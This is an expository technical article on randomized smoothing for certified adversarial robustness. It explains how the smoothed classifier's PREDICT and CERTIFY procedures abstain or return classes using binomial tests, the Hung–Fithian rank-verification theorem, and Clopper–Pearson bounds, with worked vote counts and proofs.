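# Abstention and hypothesis testing in randomized-smoothing prediction

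## Smoothed classifiers and why their answers must be estimated

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when the input changes slightly. The method runs an ordinary model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and answers with the class the model returns most often. A finite number of noisy runs can only estimate which class that is, so the classifier needs a statistical test. It abstains, or gives no answer, when the results do not support any class strongly enough.

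Researchers developed the method as a defense against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker makes to an input to change a model's answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the typical case for images, in which the change is too small for a person to notice but the model assigns the picture to a class that the attacker chose. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign.

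Most defenses against such changes have later been broken. NIST recounts that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and that another group circumvented 13 published defenses. These failures explain the interest in certified defenses, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Size usually means the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the input. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of size 1 can turn one black pixel white or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps.

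### The vote that defines g

Randomized smoothing starts with a base classifier f, an ordinary model (usually a neural network) that takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. Gaussian noise shifts each number in the input by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise level σ is the same for all inputs. At σ = 0.5, about a third of the shifts are larger than 0.5 in either direction, so an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes very grainy.

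The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return under this noise:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The most likely class, called the top class, has probability p_A, and the runner-up has probability p_B. If p_A = p_B, g has no defined answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, also give a geometric version of the definition. The base classifier f divides the input space into regions, one for each class, and the noise forms a cloud of probability around x. The answer g(x) is the class whose region holds the largest part of the cloud. If an attacker moves x a short distance, the cloud moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The classes' shares can therefore change only gradually, whereas f(x) can change abruptly.

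The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and noise at σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 194. At that noise level, the perturbations that Cohen and colleagues could certify on such images had ℓ2 norms below 2. The base classifier must handle this noise for the vote to be useful, so in practice it is trained on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply for models trained only on clean data.

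Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as PixelDP and derived its guarantee from differential privacy, which limits how much one record can influence a randomized computation's output. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a stronger guarantee using Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then proved the now-standard form of the guarantee and gave the two procedures that most later work uses. PREDICT returns a class or abstains, and CERTIFY returns a class with a certified radius or abstains.

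### The certified radius

The certified radius R is the distance within which no perturbation changes the answer of g. For Gaussian noise it is

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from this distribution falls below z. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability p and returns the z for which Φ(z) = p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) is about −1.64. As p approaches 1, Φ⁻¹(p) grows without limit.

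Suppose that σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or about 0.73.

Most papers use a simpler form. The runner-up cannot have more than the probability that the top class leaves over, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B, and using the symmetry of the bell curve, gives

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

In the example this is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The simpler form requires only one probability but gives a somewhat smaller radius, which is positive only when p_A is above one half. Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining probability typically goes almost entirely to one runner-up, in which case the radius is only slightly smaller.

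The formula describes a worst case. Among all base classifiers that return the top class with probability p_A at x, this probability falls fastest for the one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. For that classifier, a perturbation of length r lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower the probability to about 0.75 but no further, and lowering it to one half takes a length of about 0.64.

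None of this depends on how f works internally. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property, and it lets the method apply to any classifier without modification. For the same reason, the radius is conservative. Cohen and colleagues proved that the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, but for a particular f, the answer of g may be stable much further out. They construct a case in which g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the formula yields a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

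### Why the probabilities have no exact value in practice

Everything so far assumes that p_A is known, which it is for a linear classifier with two classes. The boundary between the classes is flat, and if x lies at distance D from it, then p_A = Φ(D/σ). The simpler radius formula then gives exactly D. Smoothing has no benefit here, since g and f are the same classifier, but p_A can be calculated because each class's region has a simple shape.

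The regions of a neural network have no such shape, because the network composes many nonlinear steps. The probability p_A is the integral of the noise density over the set of inputs the network assigns to class A, and no formula for that integral is available. Computing it numerically on a grid is also infeasible. For the image above, a grid with only two values for each number would have 2^150,528 points.

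Results from complexity theory suggest that the difficulty is inherent in the problem. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that it is #P-complete to count exactly how many inputs in a given range lead a network to an output with a given property. #P-complete problems are the hardest in a class of counting problems, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them. Their exact method keeps splitting the range in half until the property holds for all or none of the inputs in each piece, and it fails even on moderately large networks. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, point out that computing probabilities over a network's outputs is therefore #P-hard in general.

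These statements concern the worst case and, as Boetius and colleagues note, do not determine which problems are solvable in practice. Their algorithm computes upper and lower bounds that hold with certainty, and it solved a set of problems about an aircraft collision-avoidance system in 21 seconds on average. However, the networks in that system take only a few numbers as input, far fewer than an image contains. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, mentions another exception: smoothing distributions with only a small set of possible noise values, for which one can get the exact probabilities by running the base classifier on every value. This is not possible with Gaussian noise.

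The remaining option is sampling, which means drawing n noise vectors, running f on each noisy copy and counting the votes. Both the answer and the radius are then based on these counts. This is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds to certify one photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 such images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

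Some recent methods avoid the noisy runs at prediction time, but none obtains p_A exactly. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean input. They still need sampled votes to train and calibrate it, and their guarantee holds on average over inputs like those in the calibration set. Lin and colleagues approximate the network near x with a linear one, then sample from the much simpler distribution that results. Their confidence bound covers only the sampling, so the certificate also depends on how accurate the approximation is.

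### Coins, tests and confidence bounds

The statistics of the vote are those of coin flips. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the number of heads in n independent flips follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k heads is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k flips are heads. Each noisy run of f is such a flip, with "top class" for heads and p_A for p. When there are more than two classes the better comparison is a loaded die, and the counts for all the faces together follow the multinomial distribution. PREDICT has to identify the likeliest face of the die without knowing how it is loaded.

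The class with the most votes in a particular sample may not be the top class. For example, a coin with a 52% chance of heads lands tails more often than heads in about 30% of runs of 100 flips.

Suppose a coin of unknown bias gives 60 heads in 100 flips. A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A one-sided test counts only results in one direction, here 60 or more heads, which gives a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, 40 or fewer heads, which doubles the p-value to 0.057.

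The one-sided test is appropriate if someone decides to ask about heads before flipping the coin. If they flip first, see which side is ahead, and then ask whether the coin favors that side, the test has to be two-sided because either side could have been ahead. A vote among classes is similar, since the leading class is identified only after the votes are counted.

To turn a p-value into a decision, we fix an error level α in advance and reject the null hypothesis only if the p-value is at most α. The probability of declaring a fair coin biased is then at most α. Work on randomized smoothing usually sets α = 0.001. At that level, a two-sided test on 100 flips rejects fairness only if at least 67 flips land the same way, so 60 heads is not enough. A p-value above α does not show that the coin is fair, because a biased coin can also produce one if the bias is too small or the flips are too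 few.

Computing a radius requires a value for p_A, not just knowledge of which side is favored. The observed share of votes is too high about half the time, so it is usually replaced by a one-sided lower confidence bound, a number computed from the sample that exceeds the true p with probability at most α. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k heads in n flips, it is the chance of heads at which the probability of getting k or more heads equals α. For 60 heads in 100 flips, the bound is 0.51 at α = 0.05 but only 0.44 at α = 0.001. For 600 heads in 1,000 flips, it is 0.55 at α = 0.001.

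In the earlier example, 900 votes out of 1,000 for the top class would give a lower bound of about 0.87 on p_A. The certified radius at σ = 0.5 would then be about 0.56, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9.

Voráček adds that the guarantee applies to the procedure over repeated samples and provides no separate assurance about any one bound once it has been computed. Voráček also notes that the Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative. A sample of n flips has only n + 1 possible outcomes, so the real chance of error is below α for most values of p.

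### Sampling errors, wrong labels and false certificates

Cohen and colleagues call a smoothed classifier's answer accurate if it equals g(x) and correct if it equals the true label of the input. An inaccurate answer is a sampling error, in which the votes happen to favor a class other than the top class strongly enough to pass the test. The error level α limits how often this happens.

An answer can be incorrect without any sampling error, because g itself can misclassify the input, and α does not limit how often that happens. In the ImageNet experiment with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes per image, PREDICT gave an accurate but incorrect answer on 30% of the test images, meaning that the answer matched g(x) but g(x) was wrong. The share of inaccurate answers rounded to zero. Since g(x) is not computable, the researchers used the winner of 100,000 votes as a stand-in for it. Only a better base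 classifier or a different noise level could reduce the 30%, because taking more votes does not change g.

A certificate is false if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius R, but g returns a different class at some point within distance R of the input. This can happen only if the lower bound exceeds the true p_A, which occurs with probability at most α. Such an overestimate does not always make the certificate false, because the true region of stability is often larger than the formula gives.

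A certificate can be true even when the label is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 on every input. This classifier would be useless, yet it would be certified at every input with a radius of about 0.67σ. They also point out that an attacker may have altered the input before it is certified. The certificate then protects the attacker's class against further changes and doesn't show that the input was altered.

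## The test that returns a class or abstains

PREDICT applies the two-sided coin-flip test to the two classes with the most votes. Its inputs are the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, the number of votes n and the error level α. Cohen and colleagues wrote it as a short program with these steps:

1. Draw n votes, each with fresh noise, and count them for each class.
2. Find the winner and the class in second place. Call their vote counts n_A and n_B.
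3. Compute the two-sided p-value of n_A under the null hypothesis that n_A follows the binomial distribution with n_A + n_B flips and probability ½.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the winner.
5. Otherwise, abstain.

The null hypothesis in step 3 is that f is equally likely to return either of the two classes. Each vote for one of the two is then a fair coin flip, and votes for other classes drop out of the calculation. As with the coin, the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided one:

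p-value = 2 · P(X ≥ n_A), where X ~ Binomial(n_A + n_B, ½).

If n_A = n_B, the p-value is 1 and PREDICT abstains.

n_A is the count of the winning class in this sample, and p_A is the true probability of the top class. The winning class and the top class may differ, even though both symbols have the subscript A.

### Worked counts for 100 votes

With n = 100 and α = 0.001, if only two classes receive votes, the winner needs at least 67, as in the coin example. A split of 67 to 33 has a p-value of about 0.00087. At 66 to 34, the p-value is about 0.0018, which is above α, so PREDICT abstains. A larger α allows narrower wins, with 64 votes enough at α = 0.01 and 61 at α = 0.05.

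With many classes, the winner can pass with far fewer votes. Suppose it has 31 votes, the class in second place has 9, and the other 60 votes are spread over classes with at most 9 each. The test uses only the 40 votes for the top two classes, and a 31 to 9 split has a p-value of about 0.0007 if each class is equally likely to get each vote. PREDICT returns the winner, although more than two thirds of all the votes went to other classes. If one vote moves from the winner to second place, the split is 30 to 10, the p-value rises to about 0.0022, and PREDICT abstains.

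The table gives the fewest votes with which a winner passes at α = 0.001, for several second-place counts.

| Votes for second place | Fewest votes for the winner | Lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 0.00098 |
| 2 | 17 | 15 | 0.00073 |
| 5 | 23 | 18 | 0.00091 |
| 9 | 31 | 22 | 0.00068 |
| 33 | 67 | 34 | 0.00087 |

The first row implies that PREDICT always abstains with n = 10 at this error level, because even a 10-to-0 vote has a p-value of about 0.002.

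The required lead grows roughly with the square root of the two counts' sum. At α = 0.001 it is about 3.3 · √(n_A + n_B), plus a vote or so for rounding. A lead of 22 votes is therefore enough at 31 to 9 but not at 61 to 39, where the p-value is about 0.035. With 10,000 votes split between two classes, a lead of about 330, or roughly 51.7% to 48.3%, is enough.

### Choosing the two classes from the same votes

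A two-sided test allows for not knowing in advance which of two given classes will get more votes. However, PREDICT also picks the two classes from the same votes it then tests. The winner is the class with the most votes in the sample, so its count tends to overstate its probability. With 1,000 classes, many could have done well by luck.

Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, describe a mistaken analysis in a published survey of 20 schoolchildren, who were asked which of seven values they most hoped to embody as adults. Eight chose fame and five chose benevolence. The survey's researchers tested whether the probability of choosing fame was above 1/7, got a p-value of 0.006, and reported fame as the most likely answer. But they tested fame only because it had come first, and an answer can have a probability above 1/7 without being the most likely one. The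 two-sided test of fame against benevolence gives a p-value of 0.58.

A cautious way to allow for the choice is to test every pair of classes and divide α by the number of pairs (a Bonferroni correction). ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so each test would need a p-value of about 2 in a billion or less. If two classes shared 100 votes, the winner would then need 80 of them instead of 67.

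Hung and Fithian proved that this correction is unnecessary, no matter how many classes there are. To check whether the winner is the most likely class, it is enough to compare it with the runner-up, using the ordinary two-sided test at level α.

Their main example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, with 13 possible answers including "Don't know". Donald Trump had about 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214 and Marco Rubio 151. If Trump and Cruz were tied in the population, Trump's share of their combined 490 votes would follow the binomial distribution with probability ½. The two-sided p-value is 0.006, so if the poll was a simple random sample, it supports the conclusion at the 5% level that Trump led everyone. PREDICT would abstain on the same counts, because 0.006 is above its usual α of 0.001.

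The best earlier test for this problem, which Gupta and Nagel published in 1967, requires a fixed lead that depends only on α and the numbers of votes and classes. That lead must be large enough for the worst case, in which two classes share all the votes. For 100 votes at α = 0.001, it would be about 31, so the 31 to 9 vote above, with a lead of 22, would fail. The lead required by Hung and Fithian's test adapts to the number of votes the leading classes received. They compared the two tests at the 5% level on a simulated poll of 50 people, with one candidate at 30% and nine others sharing the rest equally. Their test identified the leading candidate about 30% of the time, and the older test did so about 10% of the time.

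### The Hung–Fithian theorem, step by step

Let p₁, …, p_K be the true probabilities of the K classes under the noise, and x₁, …, x_K their vote counts. The multinomial distribution gives the probability of these counts as

w(x₁, …, x_K) · p₁^x₁ · … · p_K^x_K, where w = n! / (x₁! · … · x_K!).

The factor w is the number of different orders in which the same votes could have arrived. Class 1 is the class with the most votes, class 2 has the second most, and class 3 has the third most.

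**The null hypothesis is a union.** The test should reject only if class 1 is more likely than every other class. The null hypothesis is therefore that at least one other class is as likely as class 1 or more so:

p₁ ≤ p₂, or p₁ ≤ p₃, or …, or p₁ ≤ p_K.

If each of these pairwise statements has a valid p-value, the largest of those p-values is valid for the whole union. Hung and Fithian take this lemma from Berger (1982). When the union is true, at least one pairwise statement is true, and its p-value is at most α with probability at most α. The largest p-value is at least as big, so the probability that it is at most α is no higher. Class 1 therefore has to beat every rival at level α, but α does not have to be divided among the comparisons.

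**The test conditions on who won.** An error occurs when some class j other than the top class wins and then passes the test. Adding up over all such classes,

P(error) = Σ P(j wins) · P(j passes, given that j wins).

If the second factor is at most α for every wrong class j, the sum is at most α times the probability that some wrong class wins, and so at most α. The bound does not depend on the number of classes because each vote has only one winner, so the wrong classes' probabilities of winning add up to at most 1.

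We still need p-values that are valid given that class 1 won. To compare class 1 with class j, we fix the total m = x₁ + x_j and the counts of all other classes. If p₁ = p_j, each of the m votes is equally likely to go to either class, so x₁ follows Binomial(m, ½) regardless of the other probabilities, which are unknown. If p₁ < p_j, a large x₁ is even less likely.

Class 1 won, so its count must also be at least m/2 and at least as large as every other count. Let t_j be the smallest value that meets both conditions. The p-value for the comparison with class j is then

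q_j = P(X ≥ x₁) / P(X ≥ t_j), where X ~ Binomial(m, ½).

The numerator is the usual one-sided p-value. The denominator corrects for the fact that the comparison takes place only if class 1 won. (Ties for first place count as a fraction of a win. They need some care, which a later paragraph takes up.)

**The class in second place gives the largest p-value.** The theorem requires a proof that this always holds, even though second place is the closest rival, because conditioning on class 1 having won can greatly increase the p-value for a more distant rival. Suppose three classes have 40, 38 and 10 votes. An ordinary two-sided test of 40 against 10 has a p-value of about 0.00002. But class 1 could not have won with fewer than 38 votes, so 40 is not surprising given that it won, and the conditional p-value q₃ is about 0.1. This is still below q₂, which is about 0.9.

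The proof relies on the Schur concavity of w, which means that w is larger when the votes are spread more evenly. For example, four votes for two classes can arrive in six orders if the split is 2 to 2, four if it is 3 to 1, and one if it is 4 to 0.

Now imagine that class 1 had won by more, with z extra votes taken from either class 2 or class 3. Taking them from class 2, which has more to begin with, leaves the counts more even. Schur concavity then gives

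w(x₁ + z, x₂ − z, x₃) ≥ w(x₁ + z, x₂, x₃ − z) for z ≥ 0.

With counts of 31, 9 and 5, for example, the result (32, 8, 5) can occur in 1.8 times as many orders as (32, 9, 4). When z is negative, class 1 loses votes and the inequality reverses. The result (30, 10, 5) can occur in 0.6 times as many orders as (30, 9, 6).

Each conditional p-value has the form B / (A + B). B is the total weight of the results at least as favorable to class 1 as the observed one, and A is the total weight of the less favorable results in which class 1 still wins. The inequality makes B larger and the terms of A smaller in the comparison with class 2 than in the comparison with class 3. A also has no more terms, because class 1 loses its lead soonest when its votes move to class 2. So q₂ is at least as large as q₃. The same argument applies to every lower-placed class, so a winner that passes the test against second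 place also passes against all the others.

**Conditioning turns the one-sided test into the two-sided one.** In the comparison with second place, winning means only that x₁ is in the upper half of Binomial(m, ½), since all other counts are at most x₂. By symmetry, that half has probability ½. Therefore

q₂ = P(X ≥ x₁) / ½ = 2 · P(X ≥ x₁).

This is the two-sided p-value that PREDICT computes. The factor of 2 is the only correction needed for choosing the classes after seeing the votes, and it does not depend on the number of classes.

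Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, gives a shorter derivation of the factor of 2, starting from the p-values. If a p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis and a researcher uses it only when it is below ½, the p-values used are uniform between 0 and ½. Doubling them makes them valid again. Testing the winner of two classes selects p-values in this way, because the one-sided p-value for "class 1 is more likely" is below ½ when class 1 leads. The same reasoning covers other rules for deciding when to run a test. The corrected p-value is the area under the selection rule up to the observed p-value, divided by the total area. This works for p-values whose density under the null hypothesis never decreases from 0 to 1. Sood shows that the common tests satisfy this condition, though discrete ones may need a little added randomness.

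### A slightly sharper bound

The sum over wrong winners gave a bound of α times the probability that the top class does not win. Hung and Fithian also show that the top class wins with probability at least 1/K. Swapping the winner's count with that of the top class never makes a result less likely, so no other class can win more often. The error probability is therefore at most

α (K − 1) / K.

For α = 0.001, this is 0.0005 with two classes, 0.0009 with ten and 0.000999 with a thousand. Hung and Fithian suggest using the slack by running the test at level αK/(K − 1). With two classes, this would double the p-value threshold to 0.002, and a vote of 66 to 34 would return a class. For ImageNet, the change would be negligible.

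Sood objects that raising the level in this way is invalid if two classes are exactly tied for most likely. In that case, the claim that the winner is strictly more likely is false whichever class wins. With two tied classes and no others, the test makes this false claim with probability equal to its full level, so raising the level raises the error rate by the same amount.

The disagreement comes from different definitions of an error. Hung and Fithian label one of the tied classes as the best and count only the other as an error. For PREDICT, the objection matters little because g is undefined at an exact tie. Wherever g(x) is defined, there is one top class, and the sharper bound holds.

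### Proof of Proposition 1

Cohen and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, PREDICT either abstains or returns g(x).

Suppose that f has a single top class at x, so that g(x) is defined. PREDICT returns a different class only if that class wins the vote and the p-value is at most α. Hence

P(PREDICT returns a wrong class)
= P(a wrong class wins) · P(p-value ≤ α, given that a wrong class wins)
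≤ P(p-value ≤ α, given that a wrong class wins)
≤ α.

The first inequality drops a factor that is at most 1. The second follows from the Hung–Fithian theorem, which bounds the probability by α for each wrong winner and therefore for all of them together.

The proof uses only the vote counts, so it holds for any f, and the noise need not be Gaussian. The votes must be independent and identically distributed, so each must use fresh noise. The error probability is for a single call of PREDICT on a fixed input. Abstentions count as calls but not as errors, so the error rate among returned answers can be higher than α.

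For the procedure as Cohen and colleagues define it, the conditional probability in the last step is at most α, although they write that it is exactly α. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the p-value can take only certain values, and usually none of them equals α. For example, with 100 votes and two equally likely classes, the p-value is at most 0.001 with probability 0.00087.

Hung and Fithian obtain exact equality by assuming that the test randomizes at its threshold. In this example, a randomized test would always return a class at 67 to 33 and would return one about 14% of the time at 66 to 34, which brings the total to 0.001. PREDICT does not randomize, so it always abstains at 66 to 34.

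Even with randomization, the probability reaches α only in the least favorable case, when the wrong winner is as likely as the top class. If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one wins a vote of 100 about 2% of the time, and only two or three in a million of those wins pass the test. The proposition still holds with "at most" in place of "exactly", because the proof needs only an upper bound.

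### Ties for first place

Sood found a more substantial gap in the original theorem. Hung and Fithian break ties for first place at random, and their p-value is calculated as if a tied class had a one-half chance of winning. In a three-way tie, the chance is only one third. Sood simulated three groups with four trials each and a success probability of ½, and considered cases where a three-way tie was possible. Given that a particular group had won, one of the pairwise tests using the original p-value rejected more often than its nominal 10%. Sood's corrected p-value weights tied results by one over the number of tied classes.

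PREDICT abstains whenever there is a tie for first place, but ties still affect the proof, because it divides by the probability that a class wins and ties contribute to that probability. One can check the bound directly for vote counts.

Let a be the top class and j any other class. Fix m, the total number of votes for a and j, and let M be the largest count among the remaining classes. If M < m/2, only a or j can come first, so a three-way tie is impossible and the factor-of-2 argument applies unchanged.

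If M is at least m/2 and j wins outright with x votes, the second-place count is M. PREDICT then tests x against M, not against the smaller count of a. In the least favorable case, when j and a are equally likely,

P(Bin(m) ≥ x) ≤ 2 · P(Bin(x + M) ≥ x) · P(Bin(m) ≥ M + 1),

where Bin(m) is the number of heads in m fair flips. The left side is the probability that j gets at least x votes. On the right are the p-value that PREDICT computes and the probability that j wins outright. The two sides are equal at x = M + 1, and each further vote shrinks the left side by at least as large a factor as the right. If PREDICT requires a p-value of at most α, then j passes with probability at most α times its probability of winning outright.

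Ties never enter this second case, so their weight does not matter. Summing over all wrong classes gives the same bounds as before, α and α(K − 1)/K. The gap Sood identified therefore affects the general theorem but not the guarantee for PREDICT.

### Where comparing the top two is not enough

Testing only the top two places predates its use for votes. Gutmann and Maymin proved in 1987 that it works for independent Gaussian measurements with equal variances. Hung and Fithian extended the result to a broad family of distributions that includes multinomial counts. Papers from 2025 extend it further and show which conditions it depends on.

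*Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) studies Gaussian measurements with unequal variances, for which the simple comparison fails. In its example, four quantities have similar means and very small variances, while a fifth has a slightly higher mean and a large variance. The fifth can easily rank below third by chance. The simple comparison is then between two precise measurements and gives a p-value of 2 in a billion, although neither has the highest mean. At a nominal 5% level, this test errs at least 34.4% of the time. The correct test compares the winner with every other quantity and uses the largest conditional p-value. In the example, this is 0.42, from the comparison with the fifth quantity.

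Votes do not have this problem because w stays the same when two classes swap counts. Two equally likely classes therefore have equally variable counts. If a smoothed classifier averaged each class's scores instead of counting votes, one class's scores could vary more than another's, and the test in PREDICT would need to be modified.

*Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) also allows correlated measurements and tests whether the first several places contain the right items, in any order. When there are enough votes for a Gaussian approximation, Sood's test for first place rejects in the same cases as Hung and Fithian's. It coincides with Tukey's test, a standard procedure that protects all pairwise comparisons at once, when there are only two items. With more items, Tukey's threshold is always higher, and for independent measurements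 it grows at least in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of items, while Sood's threshold for comparing the first two places stays fixed.

*Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (Painsky, 2025) gives a method that, instead of abstaining, returns a set of categories containing the most likely one with a chosen probability. It keeps every category whose share of the votes is close enough to the winner's. One application used a benchmark of 36 algorithms, where each dataset counted as a vote for the algorithm that performed best on it. Random forests won about 26% of the datasets, AdaBoost 14% and nearest neighbors 8%. Hung and Fithian's test could not confirm the winner at the 95% level, but Painsky's method narrowed the candidates to random forests and AdaBoost.

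A list can thus be informative when PREDICT would only abstain. But a method that must produce a valid list in every case can be worse at confirming a single winner. For the vote of 31 to 9 out of 100, Painsky's large-sample formula at an error level of 0.001 lists every class within about 30 votes of the winner, so the list would contain every class that received at least one vote. PREDICT returns only the winner.

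## Separate samples for choosing a class and bounding its probability

PREDICT tests whether the winner is the top class, but it does not estimate p_A, which the radius formula requires. CERTIFY has to find the top class and also put a lower bound on its probability. Cohen and colleagues do this with two independent sets of votes:

1. Draw n0 votes, usually 100. The class with the most votes becomes the candidate.
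2. Draw n fresh votes, usually 100,000, and count how many go to the candidate.
3. From this count, compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound L on the candidate's probability at error level α.
4. If L is above ½, return the candidate with the radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(L).
5. Otherwise, abstain.

The n0 votes form the selection sample and the n votes form the estimation sample. CERTIFY discards the selection votes after step 1. In the estimation sample, it does not use how the remaining votes divide among the rival classes. If the candidate gets 90,000 of 100,000 votes, L is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 it would be if p_A were known to be 0.9.

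The number of votes also limits the radius. If all n votes go to the candidate, L is α^(1/n), so R cannot exceed σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which is 2.46σ for 1,000 votes and 3.81σ for 100,000. With 100,000 votes and σ = 0.25, the limit is about 0.95, however good the base classifier is. Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten classes, reflect this limit. At σ = 0.25, they certified 25% of the test images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.

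### Why the same votes should not do both jobs

A Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a class chosen before the votes are drawn, but it is not guaranteed to be valid for the class with the most votes, because that class's count tends to be high partly by luck.

Suppose f returns each of ten classes with probability 0.1, and we run it on 100 noisy copies of the input, counting each output as a vote. A class chosen in advance gets 10 votes on average, but the class with the most votes gets about 15. At α = 0.001, the lower bound exceeds the true probability of 0.1 for any class with at least 21 votes. A class chosen in advance gets that many with probability 0.0008, which is within the allowed error. But any of the ten could get the most votes, so the bound for the class that does is too high with probability about 0.008, or eight times α.

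CERTIFY would abstain on such votes because no class comes near ½. Reusing the votes is less harmful under its rule. With two almost equally likely classes and 100 votes, a class needs 66 votes for L to exceed ½. Each class reaches 66 with probability about 0.0009, so the probability that either does is about 0.0018.

The error rate is at most 2α for any number of classes. If a class has probability p ≤ ½, the chance that its lower bound exceeds ½ is a convex function of p that starts at 0 and is at most α at p = ½, so it is at most 2pα. Since the classes' probabilities add up to 1, the total over all classes is at most 2α. If the top class has probability p_A above ½, overestimating p_A adds at most α, and the other classes together add at most another α. A single-sample version of CERTIFY would therefore be valid if it computed its bound at level α/2. With 100 votes, it would require 67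 for the winner, the same number as PREDICT requires with two classes.

Using a separate sample to select the class avoids this adjustment. It also works for rules that do not require a majority, where the number of classes matters more.

### Proof of Proposition 2

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and a radius R such that g returns that class at every point at a distance less than R from the input.

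Let c be the class chosen in the selection step and p_c its true probability under the noise. The estimation votes are independent of the selection votes, so given any choice of c, its count in the estimation sample follows Binomial(n, p_c). The lower bound L therefore satisfies L ≤ p_c with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose L ≤ p_c. If L is at most ½, CERTIFY abstains. If L is above ½, p_c is too, so c is the top class and g(x) = c. By the simpler radius formula, g returns c everywhere within σ Φ⁻¹(p_c) of x. The radius that CERTIFY returns, σ Φ⁻¹(L), is no larger, so the certificate is true.

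A false certificate therefore requires L > p_c, which gives

P(false certificate) ≤ Σ P(c is the candidate) · P(L > p_c, given that c is the candidate) ≤ α,

where the sum is over all classes.

The proof does not require the selection step to find the top class, so CERTIFY can use all of α for the estimation step, and the guarantee holds for any n0. The candidate could even come from a single run of f on the clean input, as long as the choice does not depend on the estimation votes.

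### What happens after a wrong choice

If the candidate is not the top class, its probability is smaller than p_A. The two add up to at most 1, so the candidate's probability is below ½. CERTIFY can return the candidate only if L is above ½, and therefore above the candidate's true probability.

With 100,000 votes, L exceeds ½ only if the candidate has about 50,490 votes or more. A class with probability 0.45 gets 45,000 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 157, so it would need a count 35 standard deviations above its mean to pass. In practice, CERTIFY always abstains for such a class. For a class with probability 0.499, the chance of passing is about 0.0001. In a near tie between two classes, the selection step picks the wrong one about half the time, so CERTIFY returns the wrong class with probability at most about α/2. Most false certificates have the right class but a radius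 based on an overestimate of p_A.

A wrong choice of class therefore makes CERTIFY abstain more often but does not weaken its guarantee. Suppose p_A = 0.55 and p_B = 0.45. In 100 selection votes, the runner-up beats the top class 13.5% of the time, and the two tie 4.8% of the time. If CERTIFY breaks ties at random, it selects the wrong class in about 16% of runs. It then abstains, and a larger n does not help, because more estimation votes only make it clearer that the selected class has probability below one half.

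The table gives the probability of a wrong choice for two classes and several sizes of selection sample.

| p_A | n0 = 100 | n0 = 1,000 | n0 = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 42% | 26% | 2.3% |
| 0.55 | 16% | 0.08% | negligible |
| 0.60 | 2.2% | negligible | negligible |

Cohen and colleagues justify a small n0 by observing that f usually gives most of its votes to the top class. At p_A = 0.9, even ten selection votes pick the wrong class in only about 0.1% of runs. The inputs lost to wrong choices also have small radii (at p_A = 0.55 and σ = 0.5, the radius would be at most 0.06), so these abstentions hardly affect certified accuracy at the radii that papers usually report. They matter more to someone who only wants a prediction.

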